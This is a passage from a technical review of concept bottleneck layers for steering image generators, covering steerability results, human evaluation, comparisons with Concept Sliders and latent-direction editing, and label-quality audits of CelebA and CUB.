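| High cheekbones | 11.8% | 9.8% | 48.1% | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| Male | 9.3% | 53.7% | 35.0% | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| Mouth open | 13.5% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Smiling | 14.3% | 25.8% | 64.5% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Wavy hair | 8.4% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% | 23.4% |
| Average | 11.5% | 25.6% | 45.3% | 65.0% | 52.3% |

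The CB-AE keeps most of its advantage on average, so the choice of targets does not explain it. But in Kulkarni and colleagues' figures, the built-in layer did better than the swap on "male" and "wavy hair", and better than the controller on "wavy hair". The improvements are therefore not consistent across all concepts, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe them that way.

The swap has no advantage over the built-in layer on birds in a GAN. In the test with 1,000 latents, the swap scored 19.9 per cent and the built-in layer scored 21.3. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average gain of 14.2 points for the swap on GANs, which combines this small loss with gains of more than 20 points on each of the two CelebA lists.

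Because the reproduction failed, the built-in layer's steering results on images have no independent confirmation. The original scores may still be correct. The released code may lack settings that the original team used, and Kulkarni and colleagues note that it covered the GAN but not the other models. The size of the CB-AE's advantage remains uncertain until someone trains both designs on the same data and judges them with the same classifier.

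### Could the search fool the classifier?

The search uses a technique from adversarial attacks, so it might change a classifier's output without visibly changing the face. Swapping carries some of the same risk, because one of the rehearsal losses rewards the CB-AE whenever the labelling classifier detects the requested concept in an edited image. Either method could add a faint pattern that a classifier labels as a smile but a person doesn't see.

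The classifiers used to evaluate the results are more accurate than the labelling classifiers and have a different architecture. This is a good precaution, but an adversarial pattern sometimes causes errors in several networks trained on similar data, so human judgments are stronger evidence.

In their Mechanical Turk user study, Kulkarni and colleagues mixed edited faces with unedited ones that lacked the concept, so that participants could not just click on every picture. All the faces came from a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ.

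| Method | Smiling, classifier | Smiling, people | Female, classifier | Female, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-AE, swap | 65.9% | 77.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CB-AE, search | 76.6% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Controller, search | 77.4% | 77.4% | 26.9% | 19.9% |

For "smiling", people saw the concept at least as often as the classifier detected it, so the edits were clearly visible. The three methods did almost equally well when people judged the images, so the search's lead of about 11 points over swapping may partly reflect what the classifier responds to. For "female", the search through the CB-AE's encoder succeeded more than twice as often as swapping, according to both people and the classifier.

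Only the controller's result for "female" looks suspicious, since people accepted 7 points fewer images than the classifier did. With about 100 images per method and concept, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The study covers one generator and two concepts, which Kulkarni and colleagues chose as examples of high and low steerability. They do not report how often people clicked "smiling" for the unedited faces. If people saw faint smiles that the classifier had missed, some of the edited faces may have seemed to smile even before they were edited.

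### What steerability leaves out

Steerability does not measure side effects such as a new hair colour, as Kulkarni and colleagues concede. It also does not measure unwanted changes to the other named concepts. An intervention on "wearing lipstick" that turned every man into a woman with lipstick would count as a complete success. The evaluation classifiers cover all eight concepts, so they could detect this error, but the papers report results only for the target concept.

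Identity is missing too. Suppose that a "steering method" simply threw away the face and generated a new one at random, and that a share p of the generator's faces smile. Starting from solemn faces, the method would produce a smile with probability p. Starting from smiling faces, it would produce a solemn one with probability 1 − p. The average of the two is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%

whatever the value of p. The same is true of every yes/no concept, so this useless method would score 50 per cent on the 16 targets that Kulkarni and colleagues use for CelebA. On the GAN, swapping scored 47.3 per cent and the controller 51.1.

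The example pictures show that both methods keep much more of the original face than a random replacement would, but the score does not measure this. When Ismail and colleagues switch on only the eight balanced concepts, random replacement would score a little under half, still well above their best model's 25.6 per cent.

This mistake can occur with diffusion models if the sampler adds fresh noise, because two runs from the same starting noise can then give two different people. A fair test has to reuse all the random numbers or use a sampler without fresh noise. Ismail and colleagues seem to have done one of these, because guidance scored about 7 per cent, and ineffective guidance with fresh noise would have scored close to 50 per cent.

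The score also doesn't measure how much an edit changes the image. An edit that raises the classifier's smile probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 counts as a failure, although the second probably changed the face much more. The percentage therefore doesn't show whether a user can get a slight smile rather than a grin.

Kulkarni and colleagues do offer some evidence on degree by mixing the original concept vector with the swapped one:

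(1 − α) · c + α · c_swapped

For a face with the logits 2.0 for "smiling" and −0.2 for "not smiling", α = 0 keeps the smile and α = 1 swaps the two values. At α = 0.5 both logits are 0.9, so the probability of a smile is one half. In the paper's example pictures, the face changes smoothly between the two ends. Above α = 1, the target concept becomes even stronger, but the hair or skin colour sometimes changes too. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

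Some later work measures side effects. In experiments with concept layers in a molecule generator, researchers counted how many other concepts stayed the same. He and colleagues proposed the Editing Precision Ratio, and Yamamoto and colleagues compared methods at the same amount of visible change. None of these experiments included an image generator with a concept layer.

### Prompts, latent directions and Concept Sliders

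Someone choosing a tool would compare a concept layer with other ways to make the same edit, of which the most common is rewording the prompt. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people tried to reproduce a goal image by prompting ten text-to-image models, and annotators rated 60 per cent of the attempts as unsatisfactory. When people could revise their prompts several times, their images came closer to the goal only 62 per cent of the time. A procedure that edited the first prompt without knowing the goal produced more than half as much improvement.

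Prompting therefore leaves room for better control. But these percentages measure how well people can reproduce a whole image, so they can't be compared with the steerability of a concept layer. Ismail and colleagues do not compare their layer with prompting. They present it as a step towards making large text-to-image models easier to interpret and debug, not as a replacement for them.

Latent-direction editing is a closer competitor. It finds a direction v in the generator's latent space along which faces start to smile, then adds a multiple of v to any face's latent. One way to find v is to train a linear classifier to separate the latents of smiling and unsmiling faces.

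The concept controller is a more flexible version of the same idea. If its network were linear, with weights v for "smiling", the search would raise each entry of the latent by the full amount ε where v is positive and lower it by ε where v is negative. With v = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the change would be (0.1, −0.1) for every face. The actual controller has several layers, so the best direction can vary from face to face. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test a linear version with the same labels, so their results don't show how much this flexibility adds.

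He and colleagues did test latent-direction methods, but compared them with sparse features instead of a concept layer. Stronger edits along Asyrp's direction for "smiling" also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender. They measured identity by comparing faces with ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Average similarity was 0.943 when a photograph was reconstructed without an edit, 0.564 after a smile edit with BoundaryDiffusion and 0.238 after one with Asyrp. These averages cover only 32 photographs, but they show how much an edit can alter a face while still producing the requested smile.

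Concept Sliders change the generator's weights instead of its latent. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a small LoRA adjustment for each concept and leave the original weights W₀ frozen:

W = W₀ + α · BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, which keep the adjustment small, and α is the position of the slider. For an age slider, training aims for the noise prediction

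prediction("person") + η · (prediction("old person") − prediction("young person"))

where η sets the strength. To keep other properties fixed, the researchers repeat the comparison with phrases that name different races, for example, and add up the differences. During generation, the slider stays off for the first steps, so the original model sets the layout.

They compared the age slider with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits an image by changing the prompt and reusing the model's attention maps, on 2,500 images:

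| Measure | Age slider | Prompt-to-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in CLIP score | 3.93 | 1.10 |
| Visible change (LPIPS) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Share with changed race or gender | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The slider aged people more strongly and changed other features less. Without the extra phrases naming what should stay fixed, the share of people whose race or gender changed rose to 0.36, so those phrases provided most of the protection against such changes. The rehearsal losses in the CB-AE work similarly, because they penalise changes to the other named concepts.

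Sliders can also control features that are hard to describe in words. The researchers found single numbers inside StyleGAN3 that control the cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. They used these numbers to make before-and-after pictures, then trained sliders on the pairs. They also combined up to 50 sliders in one image, but they support this only with example pictures.

They also found that FID can be a poor measure of edits. People preferred the images from a slider for repairing distortions in 80 per cent of 250 pairs, but the FID improved when the slider was moved the other way, towards more distortion.

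A concept layer predicts a concept and lets the user change it. A slider can make a face look older, but it does not estimate how old the face would have looked without the slider.

No study appears to have compared a concept layer with prompting, latent-direction editing or Concept Sliders on the same images. *FreeSliders* (2025), a later method that needs no training, uses Concept Sliders and a version with learned prompt embeddings as baselines. Published tests of concept layers mostly use conditional generators trained on small images of faces and birds, while Gandikota and colleagues' work on Concept Sliders mainly used Stable Diffusion XL at 1024×1024 pixels.

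The concept controller would be the easiest design to include in such a comparison, because it works on a frozen generator. For the concept "smiling", a researcher could train a controller, a linear direction and a slider on the same diffusion model, then adjust them until all three changed the picture by the same amount. They could then ask people which faces smile and whether each still looks like the same person.

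## Where concept labels come from and what they miss

Labels define what "smiling" means, both for the concept layer and for the classifiers that test it. The built-in layer learns from labels directly, and the CB-AE usually learns from them through a labelling classifier. Labelling errors can appear in the generated images, as they did when Ismail and colleagues swapped two painters' labels.

### People, captions and models as labellers

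Most of the face experiments use CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people and 40 yes/no labels per photograph. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) points out that CelebA's creators attributed the labels to "a professional labeling company" and gave no further details, so it is unclear how the company's staff decided on subjective labels such as whether a nose was pointy.

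CUB has 312 attributes for each bird. Koh and colleagues considered the individual labels noisy and replaced them with the majority label for each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", all of them received it. That is reasonable for identifying species, but a generator trained on such labels would learn what is typical of a species, even when a particular photograph shows something else.

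For their web-trained model, Ismail and colleagues took the 155 styles, celebrities and characters from captions, keeping only names with at least 2,500 images. Captions are an easy source of labels, but they don't always match what a picture shows. The caption of a photograph taken at a Van Gogh exhibition may name him even if his style isn't visible, and captions of paintings in his style may not mention him.

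In some fields, some concepts can be labeled without human judgment. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* computes properties such as molecular weight directly from the protein sequence, but there is no such formula for labeling a smile in an image.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared three labellers for the CB-AE: a supervised classifier, CLIP given only the concepts' names, and TIP, which combines CLIP's predictions with 128 labelled photographs. CLIP labels a picture by comparing the picture's encoding with those of two opposite phrases. The two similarities are usually multiplied by 100, and a softmax then converts them into probabilities. Similarities of 0.26 for "smiling" and 0.24 for "not smiling" give a probability of 0.88 that the face is smiling, so a gap of 0.02 is enough for a fairly confident label.

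### How many labels are enough

The built-in layer doesn't need a label for every image. Ismail and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA with concept labels for only some of the images. For the unlabelled ones, they dropped the concept loss and kept the task and orthogonality losses. With about 20 per cent of the images labelled, the GAN was as steerable as one trained with labels for all of them.

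A fifth of CelebA is about 40,000 photographs, or 320,000 labels for eight concepts. A fifth may not be enough in a smaller collection, because it could leave too few examples of a concept. The fully labelled GAN also succeeded in only about a quarter of interventions, so it was not a demanding standard. The test measured only steerability, and it is unknown whether partial labels affect image quality.

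For the CB-AE, the quality of the labels made a large difference. Kulkarni and colleagues tested all three labellers on a StyleGAN2 that generates CelebA-HQ faces:

| Labeller | Concept accuracy | Steerability, swap | Steerability, search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% | 9.52 |
| CLIP with 128 labelled photographs | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% | – |
| CLIP with names only | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% | 12.82 |

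The 67.3 per cent with CLIP's labels is not far above guessing. The 128 photographs recovered almost half the accuracy lost by moving from the supervised classifier to CLIP, but less than a third of the lost steerability for the search and hardly any for swapping logits. A few labelled examples are evidently more useful for reading concepts than for teaching the decoder to change them.

CLIP's labels also made the images worse. The CB-AE raised the FID by 5.16 over the original generator with CLIP's labels, compared with 1.86 with the supervised classifier. The rehearsed interventions seem to be responsible. When Kulkarni and colleagues added them to the training with CLIP's labels, steerability rose from 6.5 to 20.6 per cent, but the FID also rose, from 9.88 to 12.82. With the supervised classifier, adding them lowered the FID from 11.27 to 9.52.

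A likely explanation is that the rehearsal trains the decoder to change the labeller's output. Drawing a convincing smile is a good way to do that if the labeller recognises smiles reliably, but otherwise the decoder may learn distortions that CLIP labels as smiles. Kulkarni and colleagues give no error bars for these FIDs and did not inspect the edits for such distortions.

The labels were not the only cause of the low accuracy. With the same CLIP labels, the CB-AE's concept accuracy was 67.3 per cent with the rehearsals and 59.3 per cent without them. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report how accurate CLIP was on the generated faces, so its errors cannot be separated from the encoder's. They suggest that newer models such as SigLIP would label better, but did not test any.

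With TIP's labels, a CB-AE trained on 40 concepts handled the original 8 about as well as one trained on those 8 alone. With the longer list, accuracy on the 8 fell from 76.1 to 75.8 per cent and steerability by swapping rose from 21.5 to 22.2. The test did not cover the other 32 concepts, which are harder because many of them are rare. If the 128 labelled photographs were a random sample, only about four of them would show a bald person.

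### Why labels for rare concepts are often wrong

Suppose that 5 per cent of the people in a collection wear hats, and that a labeller recognises 90 per cent of the hats and 90 per cent of the bare heads. Out of 10,000 pictures, 500 show hats, and the labeller finds 450 of them. It also wrongly reports a hat in 950 of the 9,500 other pictures. The share of its positive labels that are right is

450 / (450 + 950) ≈ 32%

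The labeller is correct on 90 per cent of pictures, yet about two thirds of its "hat" labels are wrong. Its "no hat" labels are right 99.4 per cent of the time. For a concept present in half of the pictures, 90 per cent of its positive labels would be right. For 90 per cent of its "hat" labels to be right, it would have to recognise about 99.5 per cent of the bare heads.

The effect of labelling errors on the generator depends on the kind of error. If the mistakes are random, a network can partly average them out. With 10% of labels wrong at random, its best prediction is 0.9 for a face with a hat and 0.1 for one without, which still separates the two. But if the labeller mistakes piled-up hair for a hat, the network can learn that mistake as part of the concept. A user who switches on "wearing a hat" would then often get piled-up hair, and the layer would report a hat whether the image showed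 a hat or piled-up hair.

One remedy is to discard doubtful labels. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two labelled collections of faces, including CelebA, and used them to label 3.3 million other photographs. The classifiers also estimated the reliability of each prediction, and the researchers discarded predictions whose reliability fell below a threshold set for each attribute. They kept 123.9 million labels for 47 attributes, about four fifths of the possible total.

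A concept layer could use such incomplete labels, because the concept loss can skip missing ones. But discarding doubtful labels would leave the layer to learn mostly from broad grins and solemn faces, because faint smiles are more likely to get low reliability scores.

### What audits of CelebA found

Human labels have problems too. Wu and colleagues asked two people to label 1,000 CelebA photographs independently. They also found 5,068 pairs in which the same picture of a face appears twice in the collection, and checked whether CelebA's own labels agreed within each pair. The table gives the results for the concepts in the two lists of eight that most generator experiments use:

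| Concept | Two annotators disagreed | CelebA's labels differed on duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40.6% | 8.5% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| Wavy hair | 29.9% | 8.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Wearing lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The two annotators agreed on high cheekbones no more often than they would by chance. CelebA's labels for the same concept were much more consistent, so the company that made them seems to have followed a rule the annotators did not share. Perhaps its staff marked cheeks that were raised by a smile. A network can learn such a rule and predict "high cheekbones" accurately, but a user will take the prediction to mean something else.

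Labels for "attractive" can't be checked against a correct answer. Intervening on this concept moves a face towards whatever the labellers preferred, including any preference for youth or makeup. Ismail and colleagues called attractiveness and high cheekbones subjective, yet both count towards the average steerability scores.

For 12 more objective attributes, Wu and colleagues had two people check at least 500 photographs with each label and settle their disagreements. The error rates were often very different for positive and negative labels:

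| Attribute | "Yes" labels that were wrong | "No" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |

The errors for "bald" show the rare-concept problem in real data. About 3 per cent of the duplicate photographs have that label. At that rate, 10,000 photographs would include 300 labelled "bald", of which 130 would be wrong, and 9,700 labelled "not bald", of which 40 would be wrong. More than 98 per cent of the labels would be right, but nearly half of the photographs used to teach a generator what baldness looks like would show people who aren't bald.

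Some of the errors may come from cropping. Wu and colleagues suspect that the company labeled whole photographs, in which a necklace was visible, while their own annotators saw only the cropped faces. A generator trained on the crops would then receive the label "necklace" for many pictures that don't show one.

The audit relied on only two people, and some of the "errors" may reflect different definitions, such as how short a beard can be. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of CUB's attribute labels.

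It is also unclear how much such errors harm an image generator, since most experiments with noisy labels use classifiers. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that corrupting 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy on CUB by 16.6 per cent, and corrupting 30 per cent lowered it by 51 per cent. On a collection of animal photographs, corrupting 30 per cent lowered accuracy by only 9.4 per cent. Noise in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as noise in both concept and class labels. A bird classifier must get many concepts right at once to tell similar species apart. A generator with an unsupervised embedding might still draw good pictures when trained on the same labels, but respond incorrectly to requests.

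Cleaning the labels is possible but laborious. Wu and colleagues corrected the "mouth slightly open" labels by training several classifiers on a hand-labelled subset. The researchers accepted the labels on which the classifiers agreed after a manual check found few errors, and they labelled small groups of disputed photographs by hand. People still had to examine 60,858 photographs, 30 per cent of the collection, for this single attribute. A classifier trained on the corrected labels was more accurate than any previously reported for that attribute.

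### When the labeller and the evaluator share their mistakes

Kulkarni and colleagues use a separate classifier for evaluation, but both it and the labelling classifier appear to be trained on CelebA's labels. If so, both can learn the same errors from those labels, and the evaluation will count those errors as correct.

By Wu and colleagues' error rates, about 11.5 per cent of CelebA's labels for whether a mouth is open are wrong, nearly all of them open mouths labelled as closed. If an evaluator learned to reproduce the labels exactly, a layer that recognised every open mouth by the auditors' standard would score only 88.5 per cent, while a layer that had learned the same mistakes as the evaluator would score 100.

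A classifier could plausibly learn these mistakes because they are fairly consistent. If they were random, CelebA's labels would disagree on nearly a fifth of the duplicate pairs, but they disagree on only 3.5 per cent. Ismail and colleagues give a minimum accuracy of 98 per cent for their evaluation classifiers. If they measured it against the original labels, and the audit's error rate holds for their test photographs, the classifier for open mouths must have reproduced more than four fifths of the wrong labels.

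The same bias affects the comparison between labellers. CLIP didn't learn from CelebA's labels, so whenever its labels for "attractive" or "high cheekbones" differ from the company's, the evaluator counts an error. Some of the gap between 86.0 and 67.3 per cent may therefore reflect disagreement rather than failure. Disagreement is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the search also succeeded less than half as often with CLIP's labels, and the FID, which uses no concept labels, was worse too.

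Human judges who have never seen the labels can provide an independent check on the layer. The Mechanical Turk study used such judges for "smiling" and "male", but "male" is among the concepts with the cleanest labels. A similar study of "high cheekbones" would test the labels as well as the layer. It should report how often the judges agree with each other, since no layer can match all of them when they disagree.

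### What yes/no labels leave open

Even perfect labels can't separate concepts that always appear together. In the duplicate photographs, 44.3 per cent are labelled "male" and 48.2 per cent "wearing lipstick". If none of the men wear lipstick, a model that predicted "wearing lipstick" for every woman, regardless of her lips, would be right on 92.4 per cent of the photographs and wrong only on the women without lipstick. That is higher than the CB-AE's average accuracy in any setting.

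A user who asks such a model to put lipstick on a man will probably get a woman. The CB-AE's training includes simulated interventions, which should penalise this change because the "male" label is supposed to stay the same. But if the labelling classifier recognises lipstick partly by gender, it may not detect lipstick on a man, and the loss then rewards making the face more feminine. More labels of the same kind would not help. The classifier needs to be trained on photographs in which lipstick and gender don't go together, such as men with lipstick and women without it.

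Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the side effects of exaggerated edits could alert developers to such correlations in the training data.

Yes/no labels also leave out degree. A reading of 0.6 for "smiling" indicates uncertainty about whether the label would be "yes", not a smile that is 60 per cent of a full one. The smile may be faint, the mouth partly hidden or the picture blurred. Labelled Faces in the Wild, the other collection that Terhörst and colleagues used, has graded scores, but these came from a classifier. The researchers found the scores near the middle unreliable and removed these intermediate degrees by discarding 51.7 per cent of the labels.

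A label for a whole picture, such as "black wing color", doesn't give a position, so it cannot help a user move the bird to the left. Some questions also can't be answered yes or no from the picture. When a microphone hides someone's mouth, the label for "mouth open" is a guess. Wu and colleagues added a third value, "information not visible", which applied to 797 photographs.

### Lists and labels from language models

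Someone also has to choose the concepts. The main experiments use balanced attributes from existing lists written for recognising faces and birds. Balance makes the experiments easier, but these may not be the attributes users want to control. In most recent work on classifiers, a language model writes the list instead.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) asks GPT-4o-mini for 25 concepts for each object class. Each concept must be visible in a picture and two or three words long, and the prompt forbids the class name and any concept already suggested. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) queries GPT-3.5 six times for each class and combines the answers. It then removes concepts longer than 30 characters, those too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. The researchers also repeated the procedure five times on one dataset to check how much the list changes between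 runs.

Concept lists written without looking at the images can include things no picture shows. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, give the taste of food as an example. They instead extract features from CLIP's image encoder with a sparse autoencoder, and a multimodal language model names each feature from the pictures that activate it most. A language model then scores the named concepts, and the researchers discard those that are hard to see or irrelevant to the task. From the rest, they select one concept at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the reconstruction of the images' CLIP encodings. The resulting classifier averaged 87.0 per cent accuracy across 11 classification tasks, compared with 87.4 per cent for an uninterpretable classifier on the same encoder.

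These filters suit classification better than generation. Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give low scores to concepts that describe the background, because a classifier should not identify a boat by the water around it, but a person generating a picture of a boat may want to control the water. Excluding class names makes sense when the class is the answer, but people generating images will obviously want to ask for things like "boat". The reconstruction step is more promising for generators because it favours concepts that together describe the whole image, although a CLIP encoding contains much less detail than the pixels.

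Other methods don't use a fixed list. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies images from their captions alone, then identifies the phrases the classifier relied on. This is a recognition method, and its generative counterpart would be to generate an image from its caption. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) warns that verbal descriptions may miss visual detail needed to reconstruct an image faithfully. A generator with a concept list written by a language model would therefore still need an unsupervised embedding, or something similar, to capture the detail the list misses.

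Researchers have run some tests of automatic labelling in image generators. One used CLIP's labels to train the CB-AE, but only for eight face concepts that people had chosen. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to an open list, because users can supply any concepts as text. It also trains on CLIP's scores instead of converting them into yes/no labels. For each concept, training compares the layer's values across a batch of images with CLIP's scores for the same images, after normalising and cubing both. Cubing gives more weight to the strongest matches. If one image scores 0.9 and another 0.3, the ratio between them grows from 3 to 27.

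This could help with rare concepts, since the layer learns which images match "hat" best without a threshold that would produce hundreds of false positives. But its values are no longer probabilities, so a user can't read 0.9 as "very probably a hat". The method's small gain in steering UnCLIP is also little evidence that open lists work well for generation. Part of the evaluation is circular because one CLIP model supplied the labels and a larger one helped score how readable the concepts were, so an error common to both models would not lower the score.
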